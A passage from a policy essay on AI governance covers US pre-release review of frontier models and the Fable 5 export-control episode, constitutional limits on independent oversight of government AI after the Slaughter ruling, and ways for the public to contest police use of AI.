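Ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic, three days after the company launched its Fable 5 model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this as part of a shift of decisions about AI access from open politics to national security. The models became available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities,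 and that the defence secretary had celebrated the decision. This does not prove that the government was retaliating for the Pentagon dispute, but published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner found it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that a classified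 process decides which models need review, and recommends public criteria, a notice period and a right of appeal.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whose AI | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched authority | Unelected members | The government's | Courts, or a majority large enough to amend the constitution |
| O'Keefe's proposal | Congress and the president | The federal government's, in listed uses | A later Congress, or the courts |
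| Court review | A judge, after a complaint | That of whoever is sued | A higher court, or sometimes the legislature |
| European Commission | Unelected commissioners | Companies' general-purpose models | EU courts |
| US pre-release review | The president's officials | Companies' most advanced models | Congress by a new law, or the courts if a challenge succeeds |

Pre-release review would do nothing about the police case, because it lets a government check companies but puts no check on the government's own use of AI. It may even make misuse easier, because a company that fears losing permission to sell its best model has a strong reason to agree to the government's requests.

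### What *Slaughter* leaves possible

In a footnote to *Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts rejected the idea of "a headless fourth branch". After that ruling, a federal authority that could suspend the president's AI systems on its own would probably need a constitutional amendment. But several parts of its job could go to different institutions without an amendment.

Inspection is the easiest power to place, because the Supreme Court said that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and cited an earlier decision that treats some investigative powers as an aid to lawmaking. O'Keefe's research office fits this description. Giving an inspector the power to impose penalties would be much riskier legally, because the majority also said that an agency exercises executive power when it investigates private parties to enforce the law. The executive might refuse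 to hand over its records even to a lawful inspector. Congress could respond by withholding money or approval for the system.

Federal judges could order suspensions, since the president cannot dismiss them. Congress could help by giving people a clear right to sue over unlawful government AI, though plaintiffs would still have to show that it had harmed them. A new specialist tribunal for AI would be legally risky, because the Court left the status of such tribunals open.

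Congress cannot give itself a veto over executive decisions, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress cancel such decisions without passing a new law. O'Keefe's default ban avoids this problem because a system would stay banned unless Congress passed a law to permit it.

Congress could probably also require every agency to test an AI system, publish a summary of the results and wait a month before using it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. *Slaughter* does not govern the states, and states, cities and counties together employ most American police officers. A state could create an authority with the power to suspend police AI if its constitution allowed it.

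### Letting the public object

All these arrangements depend heavily on officials noticing a problem. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that outsiders also need practical ways to challenge decisions about AI. They write about companies, which often ask the public for advice but choose the questions and keep control of the answers. A panel's consensus may also hide the objections of people who were not present or who gave up arguing.

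Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for what they call public contestability. People must be able to organise, power must be divided, and there must be sources of information that the company does not control. The same conditions make sense for governments, which have even more power over the people affected. Civil liberties groups could have the right to bring complaints for people who do not know that a system has flagged them. The police should not judge those complaints, and outside researchers should be able to test the system.

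Citizens could challenge the authority as well as the police, which would answer part of the democratic objection to its being unelected. They could ask why it suspended one AI system and ignored another. Well-funded groups would still bring more challenges than others, and too many complaints could delay useful systems. The authority could limit both problems by paying for some complainants' experts and quickly dismissing complaints with no evidence.

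Contestability also works badly where secrecy is necessary, because a suspect who can demand to know whether the police are watching him may destroy the evidence. Publishing totals would avoid this. If the police had been required to report every month how many campaign workers from each party their system had flagged, the opposition could have raised the alarm well before the last two months of the campaign. But producing those figures would require a list of each party's workers, which the police should not be allowed to keep.
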